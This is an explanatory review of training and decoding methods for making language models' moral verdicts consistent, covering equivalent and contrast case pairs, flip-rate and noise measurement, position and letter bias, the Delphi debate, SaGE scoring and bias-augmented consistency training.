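# Making Language Models' Moral Judgments Consistent: Training and Decoding Methods

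## What consistent moral verdicts are and where a method can act

A language model's moral verdicts are consistent if they stay the same across cases that differ only in morally irrelevant ways, and if they fit the principles that the model states. Models often fail on both conditions. For example, a change of wording, order or narrator can change a verdict from "permissible" to "wrong". Researchers have tried to fix this with training methods, which change the model itself, and decoding methods, which change how an answer is obtained from it.

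Take a small workplace case, in which an employee reveals a colleague's secret.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | My colleague told me in confidence that he has fainting spells. He was about to start work on a high ladder. I told our supervisor, because I was afraid he would fall. Was that permissible? |
| Reordered | I told our supervisor that my colleague has fainting spells. He was about to start work on a high ladder, and I was afraid he would fall. He had told me about the spells in confidence. Was that permissible? |
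| Third person | A man told his colleague in confidence that he has fainting spells. He was about to start work on a high ladder. She told their supervisor, because she was afraid he would fall. Was that permissible? |
| Promotion | My colleague told me in confidence that he has fainting spells. He was about to start work on a high ladder. I told our supervisor, because I wanted the promotion he was in line for. Was that permissible? |

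The model's answer to the closing question is its *verdict*. A *principle* is a general rule from which a verdict should follow, such as that one may break a confidence to prevent serious harm to the person who confided. The original and the reordered version form an *equivalent pair*, as do the original and the third-person version. The two versions in an equivalent pair differ only in morally irrelevant ways, so they should get the same verdict, whatever that verdict is. The original and the promotion version form a *contrast pair*. They share nearly every word but differ in motive, so they may deserve different verdicts.

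Whether the two disclosures deserve different verdicts depends on one's ethics. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum's *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes utilitarianism as judging an act by its outcomes, and the supervisor learns of the danger either way. Virtue ethics looks to the agent's character and has reason to judge the two disclosures differently. Other features of a case raise the same difficulty. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on a related case in which someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models favoured reporting more often as the crime grew more serious and less often as the relationship grew closer. Hardly anyone would call the seriousness of a crime irrelevant, but closeness is harder to classify because one reader sees a duty of loyalty where another sees favouritism.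 Sorting cases into equivalent and contrast pairs therefore requires moral judgment.

*Consistency* is the agreement of verdicts across equivalent cases, or between verdicts and a stated principle. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that the impartiality of duty-based ethics, the stable preferences of consequentialism and the integrity of virtue ethics all presuppose commitments that do not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. *Validity* is whether a verdict is well founded, which requires evidence other than the model's agreement with itself. A model that answered "permissible" to every prompt would be perfectly consistent on equivalent pairs but useless. For this reason, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured the two separately in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, and found that training can raise one without the other.

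Validity is the harder of the two to measure. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that more than one response can be legitimate when moral values conflict, so an answer key with one right verdict per case can mark legitimate responses wrong. Matching people's verdicts is not quite enough to show validity either. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators who judged cases about duties named promise-keeping more often than any other principle, in 26.9% of their choices. Models used it far less and relied more on harm, respectfulness and justice. In the ladder case, where a breach of confidence is half the problem, a model could reach the same verdict as most people while giving the promise hardly any weight.

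### Three faults that look alike

If a model answers "permissible" one day and "wrong" the next, it may be inconsistent in any of three ways. It may give different verdicts on the same prompt, give different verdicts on equivalent cases, or contradict a principle it states.

*Repeat disagreement* is how often the verdict changes when nothing in the prompt has changed. It is the noise level against which other changes in verdict must be judged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Repeat disagreement ran from 4% to 13%, depending on the model. The *flip rate*, the share of equivalent pairs on which the verdict changes, was 7.5% for surface edits such as a different time of day. That is mostly within the noise, so the surface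 edits may have caused few or none of those changes. Retelling the conflict from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, which is more than noise can explain.

The two faults tend to occur together. Models flipped most on conflicts where their repeated answers already disagreed, and ambiguous conflicts had the highest flip rates. But 37.9% of the conflicts held steady under surface edits and flipped under a change of point of view, so a model can keep its verdict when the ladder case is reordered and still change it when the case is told in the third person. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the best now available, so the gap between the two kinds of edit is probably a better guide than the exact rates.

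Conflict with a stated principle needs a different test, because both answers can be perfectly stable. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, borrowed the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. They first asked a general question, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, in ten paraphrases, and took the share of answers favouring each principle. Then they posed concrete versions: an autonomous car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one person, or into two. A deviation occurs when the principle that wins in the abstract differs from the one that wins in context. They measured its size as

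D = |Pr(A | context) − Pr(A)|,

where A is the principle that the model favours in general. Zero means that the context made no difference, and 1 is a complete reversal. On their moral questions, D averaged 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Those averages come from only four general questions, and some of the deviation may not be inconsistency. Someone who accepts sacrificing one person to save five has not yet taken a position on sacrificing two. A verdict contradicts a principle only if the principle covers the case, and a short yes-or-no question doesn't make clear which cases the principle covers. Nokhiz and colleagues face a similar problem. They asked models to reason within a single ethical school, turned the answers into logical statements and found contradiction rates from negligible to 78%. Their questions about each scenario also varied the moral tension slightly,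 so a few of the contradictions may be consistent answers to different questions.

But the mismatch also appears under other methods. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some justified their choices by appealing to rights and human dignity, while the choices themselves reflected much cruder moral reasoning. The literature calls the gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments "moral hypocrisy", a term *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses.

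### How a model turns a case into a verdict

A language model takes a text, the *prompt*, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It adds one of them to the text and repeats the calculation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explain how to use a model as a classifier by ending the prompt where the answer belongs and comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers. In the ladder case, the candidate answers are "permissible" and "wrong".

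Choosing the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, is *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters. The model first computes a raw score s for each candidate, and the temperature T divides the scores before they become probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer more probable, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model judges the ladder case "permissible" with probability 0.6 and "wrong" with probability 0.4. Two runs will then disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. At temperature 0.4, the setting van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the probabilities become about 0.73 and 0.27, and disagreement falls to 39%. At temperatures close to zero, the model picks "permissible" almost every time.

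Setting the temperature to zero removes only the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt. If the third-person version shifts the probabilities of the two verdicts to 0.45 and 0.55, the model will answer "permissible" to one version and "wrong" to the other every time. Many models also write out their reasoning before the verdict. When such a model samples its output, every word of the reasoning is chosen partly by chance, and an early phrase can change the verdict.

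The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers learned in training. Prompting, as Jurafsky and Martin stress, does not change the weights. *Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. Training uses a *loss*, a number that grows as the output departs from the target. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target answer. If the target is "permissible", the loss is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total loss over the examples.

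*Reinforcement learning* trains a model without a target text. The model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more probable. The reward can be anything we can compute, including whether two verdicts agree.

### Delphi and the quarrel over conflicting judgments

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a language model fine-tuned on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of situations held back from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general model at the time.

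Small changes to a question could also make Delphi's verdicts inconsistent. It labelled practising drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It judged killing a bear or a cute bear to be wrong, but erred on killing an ugly bear. It labelled genocide "okay" if it created jobs. Jiang and colleagues listed these failures themselves and observed that such systems often have no specific mechanism to enforce consistency.

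In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) thought the problem was more fundamental. A survey can legitimately record that people disagree about morality, but a system that judges any case a user types in is telling people what they ought to do. For that purpose, they argued, conflicting judgments are "simply incommensurable", and averaging them does not help. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight. Morality offers no such measurement, and a majority can share a prejudice, such as the one many Europeans hold against Roma people. Talat and colleagues also held that ethics happens through debate, which requires someone who can answer for a verdict and someone else who can contest it.

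In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues called the argument from conflict philosophically mistaken. They agreed that a finished moral framework has to be consistent, but said the judgments that go into it do not. Moral philosophers routinely start from intuitions that contradict one another. Their usual method, *reflective equilibrium*, compares judgments about cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together. On the question of telling people what to do, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to an opinion survey, which reports common beliefs without endorsing them.

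Jiang and colleagues' reply seems logically sound, but it defends moral philosophy better than it defends Delphi. In reflective equilibrium, consistency comes from revision, and Delphi had no revision step. They conceded this, and the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as a foundation that does not itself complete the process. The comparison with surveys is even weaker, because a survey, unlike Delphi, gives no verdict on cases that nobody was asked about.

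*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) offers independent evidence that partly supports both sides. It put standard morality questionnaires to Delphi. Despite some inconsistencies, the answers formed a recognisable profile, with care and fairness ranked highest and loyalty to the group lowest, so conflicting data had not made Delphi's moral judgments random. But the profile resembled that of the mostly young, American annotators, which is close to what the critics had feared from averaging.

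The drum verdicts also don't seem to come from moral disagreement. Annotators are unlikely to have split into one camp that tolerates drumming at 12:15 and another that objects at 12:30. The network had probably learned uneven associations between phrases and labels, in which case the verdict would have flipped even if all the annotators had agreed. A consistency method addresses this narrower problem and leaves open who should be accountable for the verdict.

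### Where a method can act

The earliest point at which a method can act is the *training data*. Developers can fine-tune a model on the original, reordered and third-person versions of the ladder case, all with the same target verdict, so that it learns to ignore order and narrator. Adding the promotion version, with its own target verdict, helps keep the model from learning to ignore motive as well. Someone has to supply these verdicts, and the model learns any errors in them.

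The *training loss* offers a way around the answer key. Alongside the usual loss, a developer can add a penalty that grows as the probabilities for two equivalent versions move apart:

total loss = loss on the target verdict + λ × disagreement between versions.

The number λ sets how much weight agreement gets relative to the other training goals. The penalty alone doesn't determine which verdict the versions agree on, so two versions at 0.6 and 0.45 can both move toward 0 or both toward 1. Reinforcement learning can do a similar job with a reward for matching verdicts. *Consistency training* is the general name for rewarding a model for behaving similarly on related inputs, usually with its own answers as targets.

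*Decoding* happens after training and doesn't change the weights. The best-known method is *majority voting*, which samples several answers and returns the most frequent. (The machine-learning literature calls it "self-consistency", a confusing name here.) Voting over repeated runs of one prompt steadies the verdict on that prompt, but it doesn't make the verdict on the third-person version match. If the answers split 0.45 to 0.55 in favor of "wrong", voting makes "wrong" more certain. Voting can address flips between equivalent cases only if it pools answers to several versions.

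A *checking step* comes last. The model compares its verdict with a principle that the user supplies or that the model has stated, and may revise if the two conflict. In the ladder case, the check might find that a verdict of "wrong" conflicts with a stated rule that one may break a confidence to prevent serious harm. The conflict does not show whether the verdict or the rule should change. A philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium would consider changing the rule, but a check that treats the rule as fixed can only change the verdict, even when the rule is mistaken.

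## Building case pairs and measuring the starting point

Training, voting and checking all depend on knowing which cases should get the same verdict. If the cases in a pair differ in a way that justifies different verdicts, training the model to judge them alike makes it worse.

### Deciding that two cases are equivalent

Researchers usually have a language model write the second version of a case and then check the result. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, set two conditions for a useful rewrite. It must preserve the morally relevant features of the original, since otherwise a different verdict may be reasonable. It must also be strong enough that it could change the model's verdict, because stability under a very weak edit is poor evidence of robustness. The team asked GPT-5.4 to add irrelevant details to short moral cases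 and kept a rewrite only if the proportion of morally loaded words fell. Two experts then reviewed a sample and, after 30 cases, agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

Automatic checks catch careless rewrites, but they don't measure moral relevance. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and kept the paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on a measure that rewards similar meaning and different wording. A general similarity score could easily rate the promotion version of the ladder case as close in meaning to the original, even though the motive has changed.

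Human audits are better at this, though less reliable than their headline figures suggest. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. Both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94 passed overall with both reviewers. But when asked about unintended changes, one reviewer flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged 8, and they gave the same answer on only 75. This implies that they flagged only one rewrite in common, about what chance would produce. The audit therefore rules out gross errors but not subtle ones. For example, one "surface" edit to a conflict about body image deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, which many readers would think mattered, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

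The reviewers' own moral views also affect the decision. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, unrelated stories before moral cases. They left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties. Even then, they said they could not establish that the remaining stories were irrelevant for all purposes, because irrelevance is subjective. It would be safer to have people with different moral outlooks judge each pair, and to report results separately for the pairs they dispute.

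### From option order to point of view

Some changes are much easier to defend as irrelevant than others. The table runs roughly from the safest to the most disputable.

| Change | Example in the ladder case | What could make it morally relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Order or labels of the answer options | "Wrong" comes before "permissible" | Nothing |
| Trivial detail | The conversation takes place on a Tuesday | Almost nothing |
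| Wording or sentence order | The disclosure comes before the promise | Emphasis, or a loaded word such as "betrayed" |
| Unrelated story beforehand | The narrator had a pleasant picnic that morning | Stress or mood, if strong enough to excuse |
| Point of view | An outsider describes both people | Credibility, intention and social distance |
| Who narrates | The man with the fainting spells tells the story | Different facts and different access to motives |
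| Added commentary | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | Weak evidence about the act itself |

Point of view can carry information. In the original ladder case, the narrator reports her fear that her colleague would fall, and a reader may suspect that she is flattering herself. The third-person version states the fear as a fact, which leaves less room for suspicion. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can alter how much agency, intention and social distance a reader perceives.

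Changing the narrator is riskier still, because it can also change which facts the model is given. The colleague knows what he asked her to keep secret, but not why she told the supervisor. A model that sides with each of them in turn may be showing *moral sycophancy*, or siding with whoever tells the story, but a researcher can establish this only if both accounts contain the same facts.

Commentary by the narrator shouldn't count as an irrelevant change. In one conflict, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, and three of four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The edit kept the events the same but changed his attitude, which some moral theories treat as morally relevant.

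### Preferences for a position or a letter

Option order is morally irrelevant, but a flip under reordering is easy to misread. A model choosing between options A and B may favour whichever comes first, or may favour the letter B, regardless of what the options say. Either bias can produce flips or false consistency. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the two biases by swapping the texts, the letters or the whole lines. The table applies these swaps to the ladder case.

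| Version | First line | Second line | Choice if the model always picks the first line | Choice if the model always picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Tell | B. Keep the secret | Tell | Keep |
| Texts swapped | A. Keep the secret | B. Tell | Keep | Tell |
| Letters swapped | B. Tell | A. Keep the secret | Tell | Tell |
| Lines swapped | B. Keep the secret | A. Tell | Keep | Keep |

A model that always picks the first line looks consistent only on the test that moves the letters, and one that always picks B looks consistent only on the test that moves whole lines. A model with a real preference for one action passes all three tests.

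Zhou and colleagues ran the swaps on 12 models with 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and 687 clear ones. On the ambiguous scenarios, Llama-2-13B kept its choice 19% of the time when the texts moved, 11% when the letters moved and 90% when whole lines moved, so it was mostly choosing by letter. Gemma-2B kept its choice 32%, 88% and 40% of the time on the same three swaps, which suggests it preferred a position. Mixtral-8x7B stayed between 86% and 88% on all three. These models are old, but the test works on any model that answers multiple-choice questions.

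They also combined the three scores into one corrected score. Their measure of position bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_position = Σₛ [P_L log(P_L/Pₛ) + (1 − P_L) log((1 − P_L)/(1 − Pₛ))].

Here P_L is the consistency rate with the letters swapped, and s runs over the other two swaps. Letter bias has the same formula, with the line swap as the reference. The corrected score is the average of the three consistency rates after each is multiplied by 1 − 0.1D, where D adds or subtracts the two biases depending on the swap.

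The corrected scores averaged 60.7% on ambiguous scenarios and 84.8% on clear ones. Averaging the published rates gives 61.7% and 85.2%, so the correction changes very little. The correction as printed also lowers the score for swapped texts, which both biases have already pushed down. The pattern across the three swaps is more useful than the corrected number. A simpler remedy for routine measurement, used by Shaw and colleagues, is to ask each question in both orders and average the probabilities of each action, which cancels out a fixed preference for a line or letter.

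### How often verdicts change

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the fullest measurements on everyday moral cases. They used 2,939 forum posts from the first three months of 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 11 variants of each. Four other models gave 129,156 judgments on the variants. In each judgment, the model assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. A judgment counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

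| Model | Three repeats not unanimous | Surface edits | Point of view | Added commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Across all the rewrites, 58% of verdict flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest only redistributed blame, for example from the narrator alone to everyone. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable.

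The 24.3% for point of view combines two rewrites. Third-person versions changed 27.3% of verdicts. "First-person" versions changed 21.3%, although the original posts were already in the first person. That rewrite mainly removed the forum's slang, turning "AITA" ("Am I the asshole?") into "Am I at fault?", and the researchers changed the instructions and answer labels to match. Most of the apparent effect of point of view therefore occurred without a change of speaker, and switching to the third person added only six percentage points. The 24.3% probably reflects the forum's question and labels at least as much as narrative perspective.

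A separate experiment on prompt formats makes this explanation more plausible. In 14,400 evaluations, the same four models judged 1,200 texts under alternative formats. Agreement between the structured formats was only 67.6%. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent across repeated runs, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved, compared with 11% for Claude. Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent.

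Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the prompt format matters more than any change to the story, but their sampling inflates the flip rates for format changes relative to those for rewrites. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. They balanced the sample used to test formats so that each of four verdicts appeared equally often, which gave it many more cases whose verdicts change easily.

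The largest format effect, in which 55% of verdicts appeared to change when the models got no instructions, needs even more caution. The models often offered advice without blaming anyone, and another model had to translate their free-form replies into verdicts. That model matched two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a validation sample, so some of the 55% is probably translation error.

### Subtracting the noise

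Some flips would occur even if a rewrite had no effect. Suppose a model judges each version of the ladder case "permissible" with probability 0.9. One run on each version gives different verdicts with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The expected flip rate is 18% with no framing effect whatsoever. If the probabilities for the two versions are p and q, the expected flip rate is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average repeat disagreement on the two versions is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting gives

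flip rate − average repeat disagreement = (p − q)².

If the third-person version lowers the probability of "permissible" from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected flip rate is 42% and the average repeat disagreement is 33%. The 30-point shift in probability puts the flip rate only nine points above noise, so a small excess can reflect a large effect. To measure that excess correctly, the researcher must repeat both versions, not just the original.

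Noise and flips also need to be measured the same way. The 4% to 13% repeat disagreement that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report is the share of conflicts on which three runs were not unanimous. But they counted a flip when one new run differed from the majority of three earlier runs. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, while a new run will differ from the earlier majority by chance only about 12% of the time. Comparing the flip rate with the repeat disagreement rate therefore attributes too many flips to noise.

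If a model chooses between only two verdicts for each conflict, the proper noise level is between one-third and two-thirds of the share of conflicts without unanimous verdicts. That is about 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1 and 4% to 9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, so they probably have a small effect on that model. The same calculation suggests an effect on Claude and Qwen. Surface edits changed 8.2% of DeepSeek's verdicts, which is within its noise range, so DeepSeek is the only model whose changes could be entirely noise.

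A researcher who can read the model's probabilities directly, as Shaw and colleagues did, can compute p − q without sampling noise. This is harder with models that write out their reasoning before the verdict.

*Normalized entropy* describes how widely a model's repeated verdicts spread:

NE = −(1/log K) Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. It is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs spread evenly over all the verdicts. With five possible verdicts, a split of 12 runs to 3 gives 0.31. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 conflicts 15 times each and found averages from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek.

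Entropy helps find fragile cases before anyone rewrites them. The predicted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. But entropy can't replace the flip rate, because a model with zero entropy on both versions of a case can still flip between them.

### An early score for free-text answers

Flip rates require a fixed list of verdicts. Bonagiri and colleagues developed Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE), an early attempt to score open-ended answers to moral questions. They put the 50,000 paraphrased questions to 11 models. For each answer, a language model wrote the "rule of thumb" that the answer seemed to follow, such as "you should keep your promises". Another program turned each rule into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors.

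For n paraphrases of a question, let sim(i, j) be the similarity between rules i and j. Each rule receives a weight

pᵢ = Σⱼ sim(i, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(i, j),

and the published score is

SaGE = 1 − (λ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where λ = Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(i, j) / (n(n − 1)) is roughly the average similarity. Higher scores are supposed to mean greater consistency. But the logarithms are negative, so the formula as printed gives values above 1, while the reported scores run from 0.24 to 0.68. The actual calculation must have differed. One version that fits the reported range drops the "1 −" and reverses the sign of the entropy term. In that version, the average similarity does most of the work. If four of five rules match exactly and the fifth is unrelated, the entropy is still 95% of its maximum.

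Annotators judged whether pairs of answers to 500 questions meant the same thing. SaGE's correlation with their ratings was 0.56 when it compared answers and 0.59 when it compared rules, versus 0.52 and 0.53 for BERTScore, an existing similarity measure. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings, so SaGE is at best a rough guide to human judgment.

Bonagiri and colleagues also report no significant correlation between consistency and accuracy. They tested nine models on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. Neither benchmark consists of moral cases. The correlations calculated from their published scores are about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag. With only nine models, even 0.62 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The result shows that a model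 can be consistent without being accurate, but not that the two are independent.

### Steadier models and harder tests

The best score on SaGE was 0.681, and its creators concluded that leading models were morally inconsistent. Other tests from the same year gave more favourable results. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, put 8,000 questions to several large models, including GPT-4o. They found the answers relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations into four languages, although fine-tuned models were less consistent on some topics, such as euthanasia, than on others.

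Newer models seem to judge simple paraphrases consistently. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning on and off. Each gave the same verdict on both versions in at least 9 of 10 paraphrase pairs. Across three repeats, verdicts varied on at most 7 of 100 scenarios. Ten pairs are far too few to estimate a precise rate, but the results suggest that a training method would have little room to show improvement on paraphrases.

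The evidence on how irrelevant material affects models is more mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that several models were significantly worse than people at picking out morally relevant features from among irrelevant details. In the 2026 test of eight newer models described earlier, distracting material changed how many features the models listed but left the content of the lists largely stable.

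Shaw and colleagues found larger effects on the choices themselves. On ambiguous scenarios, an unrelated story changed the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Three of their four models were small, with three or four billion weights, and the effects were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1. The two results are compatible because a model can list the same considerations in both versions of a case and still weigh them differently, so anyone who wants to improve verdicts has to measure them directly.

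### Why contrast pairs are needed

Stable judgments are desirable only if the model still responds when something relevant changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Equivalent pairs cannot resolve this, because a model can pass by recognising a familiar story and repeating the usual verdict. A contrast pair therefore keeps the familiar wording but changes the moral situation.

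In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 scenarios from earlier moral psychology studies by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each.

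On the original scenarios, the models' ratings were almost perfectly correlated with people's, but the two diverged when the scenarios were reworded. The rewordings moved human ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for CENTAUR, a version of Llama fine-tuned on millions of human responses from psychology experiments.

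| Original | Reworded | Human ratings | GPT-4o-mini ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | To kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

In the first two pairs, GPT-4o-mini treated an act of grooming as an assault and a campaign to free the guilty as a campaign to free the innocent. Its answers would have looked consistent to someone who mistook these for equivalent pairs. Training on equivalent pairs alone could make this error more common, because it rewards a model for ignoring small changes in wording.

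GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and current models may do better on these items. The items also vary in quality. In one, a man closes a lift door on an "elderly mosquito", and in another, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth. People's ratings varied more on most of the reworded items than on the originals, so the average human rating is an unreliable standard for the strangest of them. A good contrast pair changes one morally relevant feature in a believable situation, as the promotion version of the ladder case does. Reviewers also need to say in advance whether the verdict should change and in which direction, because a model that changes its verdict at random would otherwise appear sensitive to the difference.

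## Fine-tuning on pairs of equivalent cases

The simplest way to train on equivalent pairs is to take the answer a model gives to one version of a case and teach the model to give the same answer to the other. Chua, Rees and colleagues developed this method, called *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), to make models less easily swayed by hints in a prompt (*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, 2024). BCT needs no answer key because the model's own answers are the training targets, but for the same reason it doesn't correct answers that were wrong to begin with.

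### The procedure and its loss

BCT uses a *clean prompt*, which contains only the question, and a *wrapped prompt*, which adds an irrelevant cue. If the original ladder case is the clean prompt, the wrapped prompt could add "A stranger who read this guessed 'wrong'." A stranger's guess adds no information about the disclosure, whereas the narrator's own opinion might reveal her attitude to it.

1. The developer gives the model the clean prompt and records its answer, with any reasoning. Suppose the verdict is "permissible".
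2. The developer pairs that answer with the wrapped prompt, as the target.
3. Fine-tuning on thousands of such examples makes the target answers more probable after the wrapped prompts.
4. The developer tests the trained model on new questions, both clean and wrapped.

The last step has to include clean prompts because fine-tuning changes the weights the model uses for every answer. The model could learn to ignore the stranger but become worse at judging the plain case.

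For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log p(y | wrapped prompt),

where y is the answer that the untrained model gave to the clean prompt. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, write it as a sum over all the prompts that should get the same answer as the clean one. If y contains reasoning, log p(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so the model learns to reproduce the reasoning as well as the verdict.

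Suppose the model answers "permissible" with probability 0.6 on the clean prompt and 0.3 on the wrapped one. The loss is 1.204 when the target is "permissible" and 0.357 when it is "wrong". Since 60% of the sampled targets will be "permissible", the average loss is

0.6 × 1.204 + 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.865.

The average reaches its minimum, 0.673, when the probability on the wrapped prompt is 0.6, and rises to 0.984 at 0.9. Training on sampled answers therefore copies the model's uncertainty along with its preference. In this example, the stranger's guess no longer has any effect after training, but the flip rate falls only from 54% to 48%, because two sampled answers to the clean prompt already disagree 48% of the time. BCT can remove the influence of a cue, but a model that answers the clean prompt inconsistently will continue to do so.

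This holds on average over many samples or many similar cases. If the developer samples one answer per case and trains on it repeatedly, the model may memorise that answer.

### Hints that GPT-3.5 learned to ignore

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples built from science and reasoning questions. In each wrapped prompt, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer option, which was sometimes correct. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user proposed, which is also a bias. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions, with the model's own responses as targets, to preserve its general abilities.

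Any fine-tuning can change how a model responds to hints, so they also trained a control model on clean prompts paired with clean answers. They tested both models on different sets of questions, always hinting at a wrong option. For most cues, the score is how much more often the model chose that option with the hint than without it. Taking this difference largely cancels out random variation. For "Are you sure?" and swapped options, the score is the share of answers that changed, which may include some random variation.

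| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| An earlier example gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| User passes on an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The two options swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
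| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT removed 86% of the effect on the trained cue, although the control run shows that part of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. On the eight untrained cues, the average reduction was 37%, and about a third of that also appeared in the control, which still leaves a real gain. Variety in the training hints contributed a good deal to this gain, since the reduction on untrained cues was only 20% when training used a single wording of the user's suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases.

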